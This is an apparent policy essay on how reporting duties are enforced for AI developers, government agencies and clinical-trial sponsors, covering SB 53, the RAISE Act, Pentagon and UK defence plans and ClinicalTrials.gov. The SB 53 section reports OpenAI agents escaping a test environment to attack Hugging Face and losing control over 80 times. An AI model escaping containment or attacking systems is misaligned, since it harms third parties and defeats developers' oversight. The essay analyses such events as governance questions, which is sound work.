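SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the public can see only part of what companies do under it. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, it has received.

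Anyone can read the safety frameworks, though, and compare them with what the companies do. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has done this twice with OpenAI. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which in its view this one could not.

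The second complaint, in September, depended less on interpreting a phrase. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a new framework in May to meet the requirements of SB 53. The company committed in the framework to assess every new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to give each a risk tier from one to three. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

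OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the new document as explaining how its practices fit the regulations. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The Midas Project's factual claim looks strong, because anyone can search OpenAI's published safety documents for the missing tiers. Its legal claim is less certain. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, it could argue that it followed its framework. But it would then have to explain how it met SB 53's separate requirement that large developers disclose their risk assessments when they release a model. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and treated each release as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

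No public penalty has followed either complaint. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both complaints about OpenAI's framework came from a non-profit reading public documents, which fits that prediction.

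The case suggests that a specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. If the framework had promised only to "consider loss-of-control risks carefully", the Midas Project would have had nothing to check. But OpenAI's experience is unlikely to encourage other developers to put a specific figure, such as a safety share, in their frameworks.

### The attack that fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. California took the position that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the statute, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test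 designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, regards the law's narrowness as its strength because it lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a reasonable argument for limiting what companies must do, but it is weaker when applied to reporting, because officials need reports of near misses to find out which risks are real.

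Widening the definition would solve only part of the problem. According to the state's later complaint against OpenAI, the company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a company discovers it, so a company that monitors its models badly could have less to report than one that monitors them well. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

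### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed its models, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape.

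The case also shows how hard it is to get information without a detailed reporting duty. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the office says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions, and the complaint says the full extent of the problem is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency".

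OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), its spokesman called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent". He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

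The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants, so if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, they would owe:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for instance by treating every misleading statement as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. It also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices. Such an order might affect safety spending more than any fine, because OpenAI would have to pay for the safeguards the judge required.

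### What California has still to decide

Ten months after SB 53 took effect, basic questions about how to implement it were still open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists several, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

The first question is particularly hard to answer because SB 53 has no register of developers. Each company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. If Larkfield published nothing, the state would need to know roughly how much training compute it had used to tell whether it was exempt or breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report that figure. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers relates to the second question. The Midas Project and OpenAI would have had less to disagree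 about if the state had specified how a company must report against its framework.

Carnegie is more optimistic than Americans for Responsible Innovation about checking what companies claim. Its report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify them. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, so both groups seem to agree that verification is unfinished.

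Verification requires people who understand the technology, and the state competes with the companies it regulates to hire them. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Duties and fines that have not begun

South Korea's duties have applied since January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. It planned to investigate only exceptional cases during that time, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Even after the grace period, the ministry must order a company to comply before fining it, so the first fine would probably come well into 2027 at the earliest.

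A grace period gives companies time to understand a new law, and it doesn't have to delay enforcement indefinitely. The EU's year without enforcement powers ended on schedule, and its first requests followed within a month. It would help if the Korean ministry tracked which companies had submitted results during the grace period, so that it could start with those that hadn't.

New York had planned to open its registration portal in November 2026 and did so on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state has also issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risk assessments, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fixed deadlines make late summaries much easier to identify than under California's law, which lets a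 developer choose another "reasonable schedule".

New York is still in the early stages of staffing DIGIT, the new office in its Department of Financial Services. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul appointed the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join over the following weeks and months. A research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help the office review developers' frameworks. If that works as planned, people with technical training will read the state's reports from the start.

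EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce AI law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the state could take action against a company that failed to register, but declined to give details.

The first real test will come in January, when the office can check whether every company that should have registered has done so. It doesn't know every developer's training compute, but it could start with the companies that have published frameworks in California. The two laws use the same thresholds, so a company that has accepted a large developer's duties in one state would find it hard to argue that it is too small in the other.

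Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor could ask how a company pays for the safeguards it describes. California and New York do not routinely ask this.

### Asking without a statute

Legislators can write to a company and ask for information. In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI, among other things, whether it would honour its pledge to devote 20 percent of its compute to safety. OpenAI replied soon afterwards that it was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that this covered work across the whole company, not just one team.

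OpenAI replied promptly to the senators but gave no figure for the compute it had used. Its original pledge covered only research on controlling superhuman AI, but it was now counting safety efforts of every kind, including work it might have done anyway, such as testing new products. The senators could object, but they had no agreed definition to hold OpenAI to and could not impose a penalty.

In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. A senator's letter can't compel a company to hand over documents, but a congressional committee can subpoena them. Bonta's experience suggests that even a subpoena may not get them quickly. A company may also have no useful records to produce if it was never required to keep them.

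Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' laws, have also turned to voluntary measures. On 4 September they asked leading AI companies to negotiate a shared framework for pacing development, with independent verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They stressed that the framework was not a substitute for legislation.

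The White House accord of late September is also voluntary, so officials can't fine a company that fails to appoint the auditors the accord describes. But auditors who ask about safety resources could still lead a company to start keeping the records that a reporting law would need.

Bonta bases his case partly on the argument that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. A company that signed the accord and ignored it might face a similar claim, but the state would have to prove that the company had misled people, which is much harder than proving that a report is missing.

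### Federal moves against state laws

States do most of the American enforcement described here, and the federal government has tried to limit it. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

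Supporters of a single federal rule argue that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and slow the United States in its competition with China. They add that a model developed in one state is used in all of them, so the strictest state could set policy for the whole country. State laws are already somewhat inconsistent, since California and New York set different deadlines for incident reports and only Illinois will require an audit.

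The argument about start-ups is weak for these laws, because most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a company can manage two deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The argument for national rules is stronger, since an attack by an escaped AI agent can cross state borders and federal agencies have intelligence that states lack. That argument supports a federal reporting duty, but it doesn't justify removing state duties before a federal one exists.

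The prospect of a federal override could weaken enforcement even if Congress never passes one. If Larkfield expected Congress to override state law within a year, it might put off building a costly system to track its compute. An attorney general might hesitate to spend two years on a case that Congress could end halfway through. New York is hiring staff under the same uncertainty, and the federal office that the FRONTIER Act would put in charge doesn't exist yet.

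## Multi-year plans and spending reports owed by executive agencies

Congress requires federal agencies to submit spending plans, strategies and accounts of their work. Many of these reports arrive late, incomplete or not at all, even though Congress approves the agencies' funding every year. It has less power over a company it doesn't fund, so a legal duty alone is unlikely to get a spending plan from an AI developer.

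### The five-year defence programme

Every year the US Secretary of Defense must send Congress a future-years defense program, a plan that covers the coming budget year and at least the four years after it. Section 221 of GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the figures to match the President's budget. The Defense Department must supply them as an unclassified database and put any classified material in a separate annex. Its comptroller, who runs its finances, must certify that the underlying data are accurate, but section 221 sets no penalty for a false certificate or for submitting nothing.

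Forward plans are most useful a year or more later, when readers can compare them with what happened. In 2025, for example, a draft bill added $600 million to the $200 million that the Pentagon had requested to wind down the E-7, a radar aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Budget Season Like No Other*, the total was more than double what the Air Force had projected a year earlier for 2026.

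Until 2017 the programme was due "at or about the time" of the President's budget, but Congress then changed the deadline to no later than five days after the budget. The new deadline is more precise, but it still depends on when the President submits the budget. Another law requires the budget by the first Monday in February. CSIS's *Long Wait for FY 2026 Budget Could Hinder Congressional Consideration* reports that the White House last met that date for fiscal 2016. If the budget is four months late, a defence programme submitted within five days of it is still on time under section 221.

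The budget for fiscal 2026, the year that began in October 2025, was due on 3 February 2025. At a hearing on 5 June, members of both parties complained that they still had no full defence budget. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam DOD Budget Delay, Space Force Cuts* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned that Congress might have to act on its own. The department had still not released its five-year programme the following spring. The Congressional Budget Office's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) explains that the office normally bases its long-term projections of defence costs on that programme. Without it, the office had to find another basis for projections running to 2040.

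A new administration has some excuse, because it has only weeks to write its first budget. President Biden's first, for fiscal 2022, also came without a five-year programme. But the fiscal 2027 budget was the Trump administration's second, and the White House released only an outline on 3 April 2026, two months after the deadline. The outline proposed about $1.5 trillion for defence without a full breakdown. According to MeriTalk, Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said the gap originated with the White House's budget office, not Army officials. Legislators questioning the Army would therefore not reach the people who were holding back the figures.

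### The 30-year shipbuilding plan

Section 231 requires the Navy to submit a 30-year shipbuilding plan with each year's defence budget. According to GovInfo's text of the section, the plan must include the estimated cost of each vessel, the funding needed each year for every class of ship, the cost of operating the ships, and each ship's expected life. If a ship's expected life has changed since the previous year's plan, the Navy must explain why.

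The Secretary of the Navy must also certify that the budget and the five-year defence programme contain enough money to buy the ships on schedule. The Congressional Budget Office then has 60 days to report on whether the funding is sufficient. Both checks depend on the five-year programme and fail without it. For fiscal 2026, the programme had not been released, so the Secretary had little basis for certifying that it contained enough money.

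The budget reached Congress in February 2020 without the shipbuilding plan, because Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, was holding the plan back while his staff studied what fleet the country needed. Congress received it in December, about ten months late.

Section 231 also requires a limited variance report. If the new plan includes fewer warship purchases over the next ten years than the last one, the Defense Secretary has 15 days to brief the defence committees. The briefing must identify each ship that has lost its funding, the money already allocated to it, and the effect on the shipyard's workload.

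Congress requires fuller variance reports for other defence spending. Since fiscal 2024, the Defense Department has had to compare the money it needs to modernise its encryption on time with the money it plans to spend, and explain any difference. It must also state how many times it has extended the life of equipment that is past its replacement date. For Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against Islamic State, the department must report the previous year's spending, justify significant changes in its request, and disclose significant changes in its methods or spending categories. This last requirement makes it harder to relabel costs, something AI developers could do with safety spending.

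Agencies don't yet track the cost of data for AI programmes, so Congress first asked for a way to estimate it. In December 2024 it gave the department's AI office 180 days to plan how to include this cost in the budgets of programmes that use AI. The plan had to contain a framework for estimating the cost. The department then had 90 days to begin using it, and must brief Congress at least once a year until 2027. Starting with a method makes sense because figures produced without an agreed one would be hard to compare.

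### Britain's Defence Investment Plan

Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes its forward plans by practice and ministerial promise, as no statute like section 221 requires it to. From 2012 it produced a ten-year Equipment Plan, which the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, examined. The NAO's *Equipment Plan 2023 to 2033* found that forecast costs exceeded the budget by £16.9 billion, the largest deficit since the plans began. In the previous year's plan, forecast costs were £2.6 billion below the budget.

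That was the last Equipment Plan the NAO could examine. *The Curious Case of the Delayed Investment Plan*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, describes how the plans had become less detailed for several years, until the ministry could not produce any detailed figures for scrutiny. An annual report can therefore decline so gradually that the legislature may not notice a clear point of failure.

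The replacement was the Defence Investment Plan, which ministers intended to publish soon after a defence review in June 2025. They then promised it for the autumn, and later it was supposedly almost ready before Christmas. As Christmas approached, officials argued that a winter publication would still fall in 2025. Airforce Technology's *A defence circus like no other* reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeatedly answered questions in Parliament by saying that the ministry was "working flat out" and would publish as soon as possible. On 26 February 2026 he promised only that the plan would appear "this year". Because the duty rested on promises, the government could replace each deadline with a looser one.

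The UK Ministry of Defence published its Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026. The plan covers ten years but gives detailed figures for only the first four. The ministry's budget for those four years is £297.7 billion, and it assumed another £611.9 billion for the remaining six, so only about a third of the money is planned in detail. Economics Observatory's *Does the UK's Defence Investment Plan deliver* adds that the new plan lacks the affordability analysis that the earlier Equipment Plan contained. Tan Dhesi, who chairs the House of Commons Defence Committee, had to ask officials several times what the plan offered industry beyond the four-year budget settlement.

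While the plan was delayed, the ministry announced a contract for 23 helicopters in March 2026, before it had settled its priorities. It expected to spend £680 million on the contract over four years. The NAO says that such decisions constrained the rest of the plan. According to Public Finance's *Military spending plan delays undermine credibility with allies, PAC warns* (2026), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that the lack of a credible plan was raising costs and damaging Britain's standing with its allies.

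### How often agencies comply

A few prominent plans can't show how often agencies comply in general. Two groups of American researchers have studied compliance across many reports.

In a Stanford University study, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022) checked whether agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. Under one order, the White House required each agency that regulates the private sector to produce a plan describing its legal powers over AI and how it intended to use them. Only five of the 41 agencies they examined had published a plan. The researchers could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of all the requirements they studied. Roughly half or more of the agencies had also failed to publish an inventory of their own uses of AI.

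The study measured what the public could see, so it may have missed plans that agencies finished but didn't post. Some of the 41 agencies may also have decided that they had no relevant powers, but an agency that decides this and tells nobody looks the same as one that ignored the order. The proposed American rule on compute reports would have avoided this ambiguity by making companies confirm when they had nothing to report.

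The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the AI inventories again in December 2023, when more agencies were filing them. Of the 23 agencies it examined, 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and the other three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use, while the other 15 left gaps or made errors.

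The other study, *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, Harvard Law Review, 2020), concerns secrecy and foreign affairs. Presidents make most international agreements without asking the Senate to approve them as treaties. A 1972 law, the Case Act, required the State Department to send Congress the text of every such agreement within 60 days after it took effect. The study uses records of more than 5,000 agreements reported since 1989, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. It concludes that the government failed to report many others, sent some late, and often cited legal authority that did not clearly support the agreement.

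Missing agreements are much harder to count than missing AI plans. The Stanford researchers had a list of agencies and could look for each one's plan. Nobody outside the executive branch has a complete list of the agreements it makes, so Congress can't tell from the ones it receives how many are missing.

### Why agencies don't deliver

The simplest explanation is that nothing happens to an agency that fails to report. This fits both the missing AI plans and the missing five-year programme for fiscal 2026, for which section 221 provides no penalty. But the lack of penalties can't be the whole explanation, because five agencies published AI plans under the same rules as the 36 that didn't.

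An unsettled budget better explains the British delay. The National Audit Office's *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain* reports that in June 2025 the Ministry of Defence expected its costs to exceed its budget by £1.4 billion. A more detailed review raised the gap to £28.8 billion by November. The ministry's draft plan was still £18.3 billion over budget in February 2026, and officials agreed that only the Prime Minister and the Chancellor could resolve the difference. John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary during the dispute, accusing the Prime Minister of failing to fund the plan properly, according to LBC's *Military will struggle to meet defence investment goals, spending watchdog warns*. In June the Treasury provided another £11.6 billion in cash and agreed other measures worth £3.4 billion, and the plan appeared within weeks.

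The same ministry delivered its annual accounts on time in July 2026. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records its chairman, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, congratulating officials on this at a hearing about the late plan. Accounts record money already spent, so a department can complete them while ministers argue about the future. A forward plan requires ministers to settle that argument, or at least makes their disagreement visible.

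Congress creates some of this uncertainty. It did not approve a defence budget for fiscal 2026 until February 2026, five months into the year and in the same month that the next budget was due. When a fiscal year begins without an approved budget, agencies usually run on temporary funding. Officials on the F-35 fighter programme told GAO that they constantly revise their budget during such periods, and estimated that this takes 20 percent of their financial staff's time. Late budgets therefore leave agencies with less staff time for reports.

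Other agencies had never had staff with the necessary expertise. Lawrence and colleagues blamed the missing AI plans largely on a shortage of resources, senior leadership and technical expertise. The State Department relied on other agencies to tell it which international agreements they had signed, but an official in an agriculture or energy department might not know that an arrangement with a foreign counterpart was binding and had to be sent to Congress.

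An agency may have good reason to keep its spending plans secret, or it may use secrecy as an excuse not to report. In 2020 the Pentagon asked Congress to end the unclassified version of the five-year programme, arguing that adversaries could piece together sensitive information from it. Congress did not agree, and section 221 still requires an unclassified database with a classified annex. The annex resolves most of the Pentagon's objection because the department can protect a secret programme without withholding the rest of the plan.

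Agencies also owe too many reports, and Congress keeps enlarging the ones it receives. It added operating costs to the shipbuilding plan in 2018 and expected service lives in 2021. In 2022 it required a separate plan for maintaining ships, and it added more assessments and briefings in each of the next two years. The frequent changes have made the law harder to follow. Section 231 requires a risk assessment if the plan falls short of the force requirements "identified in subsection (b)(2)(B)". Congress renumbered the list in 2017, so that paragraph now covers the construction of auxiliary ships, and the force requirements are in the next one. The intention is still clear enough, but a reluctant department could argue that the text doesn't require the assessment.

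Individual legislators gain little by insisting on an overdue report. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared routine checking to a police patrol and relying on complaints from the public to a fire alarm. They argued that legislators prefer the fire alarm because patrols take time and find many problems that no voter has complained about. A missing spending table is a typical example of such a problem.

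Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence programme, shows that this can happen even when legislators notice. In 2025 Congress passed a law that gave the programme $23 billion and required budget data on it. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say* reports that the negotiators of the next defence spending bill complained that they still didn't have the data. They put the complaint on record, but many legislators supported the programme and would not have wanted to stop it over a missing report.

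### Why courts seldom help

If Congress leaves enforcement to the courts, they may decline to judge whether a report is adequate. In *NRDC v. Hodel* (1988), environmental groups challenged the government's programme for leasing areas of the seabed to oil and gas companies. They argued, among other things, that the Interior Secretary had sent Congress an inadequate report on leasing off California. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to judge the report's quality because Congress had asked for it and was in the best position to decide whether it was good enough. The judges added that federal law contains a great many reporting duties, so reviewing one report would invite lawsuits over the rest.

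Another appeals court took a similar view in *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), which concerned reports on how migration from Pacific island states affected American territories and Hawaii. The court held that such a report has no legal effect on anyone, so it isn't the sort of final decision that courts review. Legislators face an extra obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a loss of power that affects the whole institution.

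There is at least one important exception, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007). The Global Change Research Act of 1990 required the government to produce a climate research plan and a scientific assessment at regular intervals, and by 2007 both were overdue. A federal court in California ordered the government to produce them by fixed dates the following year. The plaintiffs had a stronger case than those in *Hodel* because the law entitled the public, as well as Congress, to the information. The judge also had to decide only whether an agency had missed a deadline, not whether a report was good enough.

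The contrast suggests that a court is more likely to enforce a duty with a fixed date and a public right to the result. Even then, a lawsuit can take a year or more, and the figures quickly become less useful. The Brennan judgment also came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### Withholding money

Congress's own strongest tool is a clause that stops an agency from spending part of its budget until it delivers a required report. Section 231 automatically limits the Defense Secretary to using 25 percent of what remains in a fund for emergencies and extraordinary expenses if the shipbuilding and maintenance plans and their certificates are missing. The limit ends when the documents arrive.

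An earlier version of this clause was in force when Esper held back the plan in 2020, and it did not produce the plan on time. At that point it restricted half of a similar fund belonging to the Secretary of the Navy, who was not the person causing the delay. Congress amended the clause at the start of 2021 to restrict the Defense Secretary's money instead. This aimed the penalty at the right office, but the amount at stake is still small. Spending laws have usually capped the fund in the tens of millions of dollars. If it held $40 million, the clause would block $30 million:

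$30 million ÷ $1.5 trillion = 0.002 percent of the proposed defence budget for fiscal 2027

The new version doesn't seem to have worked for fiscal 2026 either. The Navy could not give a proper certificate without the five-year programme, so the limit should have applied, but the department still had not released the programme by April 2026.

A much larger restriction had a better result. In October 2006 Congress provided about $1.2 billion for fencing, cameras and sensors along the country's borders, but blocked $950 million of it, roughly 80 percent, until the Department of Homeland Security submitted a spending plan. GAO had to review the plan and the appropriations committees had to approve it. The department submitted the plan in early December. The officials who had to write it also needed the blocked money.

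But GAO found that the plan lacked detail about activities, milestones and costs. The threat had helped ensure that a plan was submitted, but had done much less to ensure that it was specific. The committees could reject the plan and ask for more detail if they were willing to delay the programme while they waited.

Withholding money also fails when nobody can see that a report is missing. In 1987 Congress barred agencies from spending money to carry out any international agreement that the State Department hadn't reported within 60 days. Bradley and colleagues found that agencies still made agreements that Congress never saw. The officials who had to obey the ban were often the ones who had failed to report the agreement or had not realised that they should. Many agreements also cost little to carry out, so there was not much money to withhold.

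A funding restriction large enough to worry an agency can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the delay. Blocking most of a shipbuilding budget would idle shipyards in legislators' own districts. Agencies know this, so they may not believe the threat. The best target is probably money that matters to the official responsible but not to the public. Congress tried a version of this in December 2025, when it restricted a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he provided several overdue items, including video of military strikes on boats.

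The House of Commons can't easily copy this approach. It votes on departments' spending, but the government normally has a majority, and refusing the money would amount to a vote against the government. British committees rely instead on hearings and the NAO's reports.

### Auditors, publication and expiry dates

An audit office can force a department to explain itself, but it usually needs a document to audit. The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the MoD's investment plan* announced a study of whether the Ministry of Defence could afford its plan, then noted in May 2026 that the ministry still hadn't published one. The study's results came out on 25 November, almost five months after the plan. By then the Public Accounts Committee had already questioned officials about the plan without the audit's findings.

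When the NAO eventually reported, it used its access to the ministry's records to show that the delay came from the £28.8 billion gap and to trace how the gap had shrunk. Parliament couldn't have got this from ministers' answers. The NAO also recommended annual updates to Parliament on how well the ministry was delivering the plan. An audit office could explain a delay sooner if the law required it to report on the delay once a deadline passed, even when the department had published nothing.

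Publication also helps with enforcement. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of December 2022 requires agencies to publish many of their reports to Congress on a public website. It also directs the government's publishing office to list, where practicable, the reports that agencies have failed to submit. Such a list would let journalists, researchers and rival politicians see what is missing, so enforcement would no longer depend on a busy committee. The Stanford study, for example, was possible only because agencies were supposed to publish their AI plans.

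In the same month, Congress strengthened the rules on international agreements. The State Department must now report every month and publish most agreements, and the rules also cover important non-binding arrangements. Each agency that makes agreements must appoint an officer responsible for reporting them, and GAO must audit compliance. These changes address the reasons reports went missing. The officer can collect agreements from colleagues who don't know the rules, and an auditor with access to agency files can look for agreements that nobody reported.

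Expiry dates can reduce the number of reports, which publication and auditing do not, by ending a duty automatically unless the legislature renews it. In 1995 Congress passed a law that ended most of the recurring reports on a long official list after about four years. A later law set 31 December 2021 as the end date for another group. Justia, a legal publisher, reproduces a note about that end date under the section on the shipbuilding plan. Congress evidently still wanted the plan, because it kept the section in force and has since added to it several times.

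When a report has no expiry date, Congress may scale it back gradually before abolishing it, so officials can spend years producing one that few people use. In 1997 Congress created a monthly report on how the Defense Department moved money within its operating budget. It made the report quarterly in 2003 and twice-yearly in 2011, then abolished it in 2015, after 18 years.

An expiry date carries the opposite risk, that a useful report ends because nobody remembers to renew it. Congress can restore a report later, as it did at the start of 2021 with a separate plan for buying military aircraft that it had removed from the law in 2018. But analysts lost the years in between, which made it harder to compare the new plan with the old one. A renewal vote after five or six years would allow time to see whether a report is useful and make its supporters explain why they still need it.

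### The executive's own case

Officials have reasonable objections to some of these duties. Jeremy Pocklington, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, told the Public Accounts Committee that detailed figures for the later years would have "a sort of spurious accuracy". He said the war in Ukraine was changing military technology from week to week, and nobody could know which drones the ministry should buy in five years' time. The ministry's forecasts partly support him, since its estimate of the funding gap for just four years grew twentyfold within months.

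His argument fits drones better than submarines or nuclear weapons, which take decades to build and which the ministry has already committed to. Clifton-Brown described the result as a costed programme for four years with "a wish list" for the next six. The ministry could have given a range for each large programme in the later years and marked the rest as uncertain. Suppliers would have learned more from that than from a blank, and the ministry would not have claimed a precision that nobody had.

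The government also argued that it was better to get the plan right than to publish quickly. The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* gives this some support, because it found that the ministry improved its cost estimates and some of its savings plans during the extra year. If the ministry had published on time using its estimates from June 2025, it would have told Parliament that the gap was £1.4 billion. But the ministry knew the larger figure by November and could have given Parliament a short interim report then. A deadline that allows for such a report is more realistic than one that forces officials to choose between publishing bad figures and publishing nothing.

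Reports also cost money to prepare. The Pentagon prints the estimated cost on the cover of many reports it sends to Congress, partly to remind legislators of the expense. An agency that owes hundreds of reports will put its best people on a few of them, and those may not be the reports legislators need most.

American presidents of both parties have also argued that Congress can't dictate their recommendations, because the Constitution leaves it to the President to recommend measures he considers necessary. A five-year spending plan is partly a recommendation about future budgets, so this objection has some force against it. When signing laws with reporting duties, presidents have often reserved the right to withhold information that would reveal internal deliberations or harm diplomacy or national security.

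This objection has much less force against a report of past spending. The Constitution also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of the public money it receives and spends. Congress can therefore require an agency to report how it spent last year's money more confidently than it can require a president to disclose what he or she will propose in four years. A private company has no such constitutional role to protect, though it can raise similar objections about cost, uncertainty and secrets.

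## How reporting duties on companies have been enforced in other industries

A government can fine a company for a missing report, which Congress can't easily do to an agency, but it may never do so. American law has long allowed large daily fines for missing clinical-trial results, but the regulator has never listed one. Many European data centres failed to file energy reports, partly because governments weren't ready to receive them.

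### Clinical trials

Researchers who run clinical trials have often left disappointing results unpublished, so doctors see mostly the successes and treatments look better than they are. The US Congress tried to fix this with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. For certain trials of drugs and medical devices, the Act requires the sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) to post results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors that don't.

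For a decade nobody could measure compliance properly, because it was unclear which trials the law covered. A 2012 study found that only 22 percent of trials had reported, but it included some that were not required to report. A government rule that took effect in January 2017 linked the law's criteria to specific entries in the register, so outsiders could work out which trials were due to report. Some doubt about coverage remained, and *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that a federal court ruling in February 2020 extended the duty to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017.

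DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the first full count under the new rule in *The Lancet* in 2020, in a paper titled *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded the whole register, which held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019. They removed 294,817 that the rule didn't cover, 16,650 that weren't due yet and 666 with official permission to report later, which left 4,209. They excluded a trial if gaps in the public data made it unclear whether it was due, so the count should err in the sponsors' favour.

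Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these trials (41 percent) on time and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. Reporting was worse on a similar European register, where sponsors had reported about half of the trials due by 2018, whether on time or late, compared with 64 percent of the American ones in 2019.

The study didn't assess the quality of the results, but earlier research had found them generally good and often more complete than journal articles. This may be partly because the register's standard tables require sponsors to list side effects rather than summarize them in reassuring terms.

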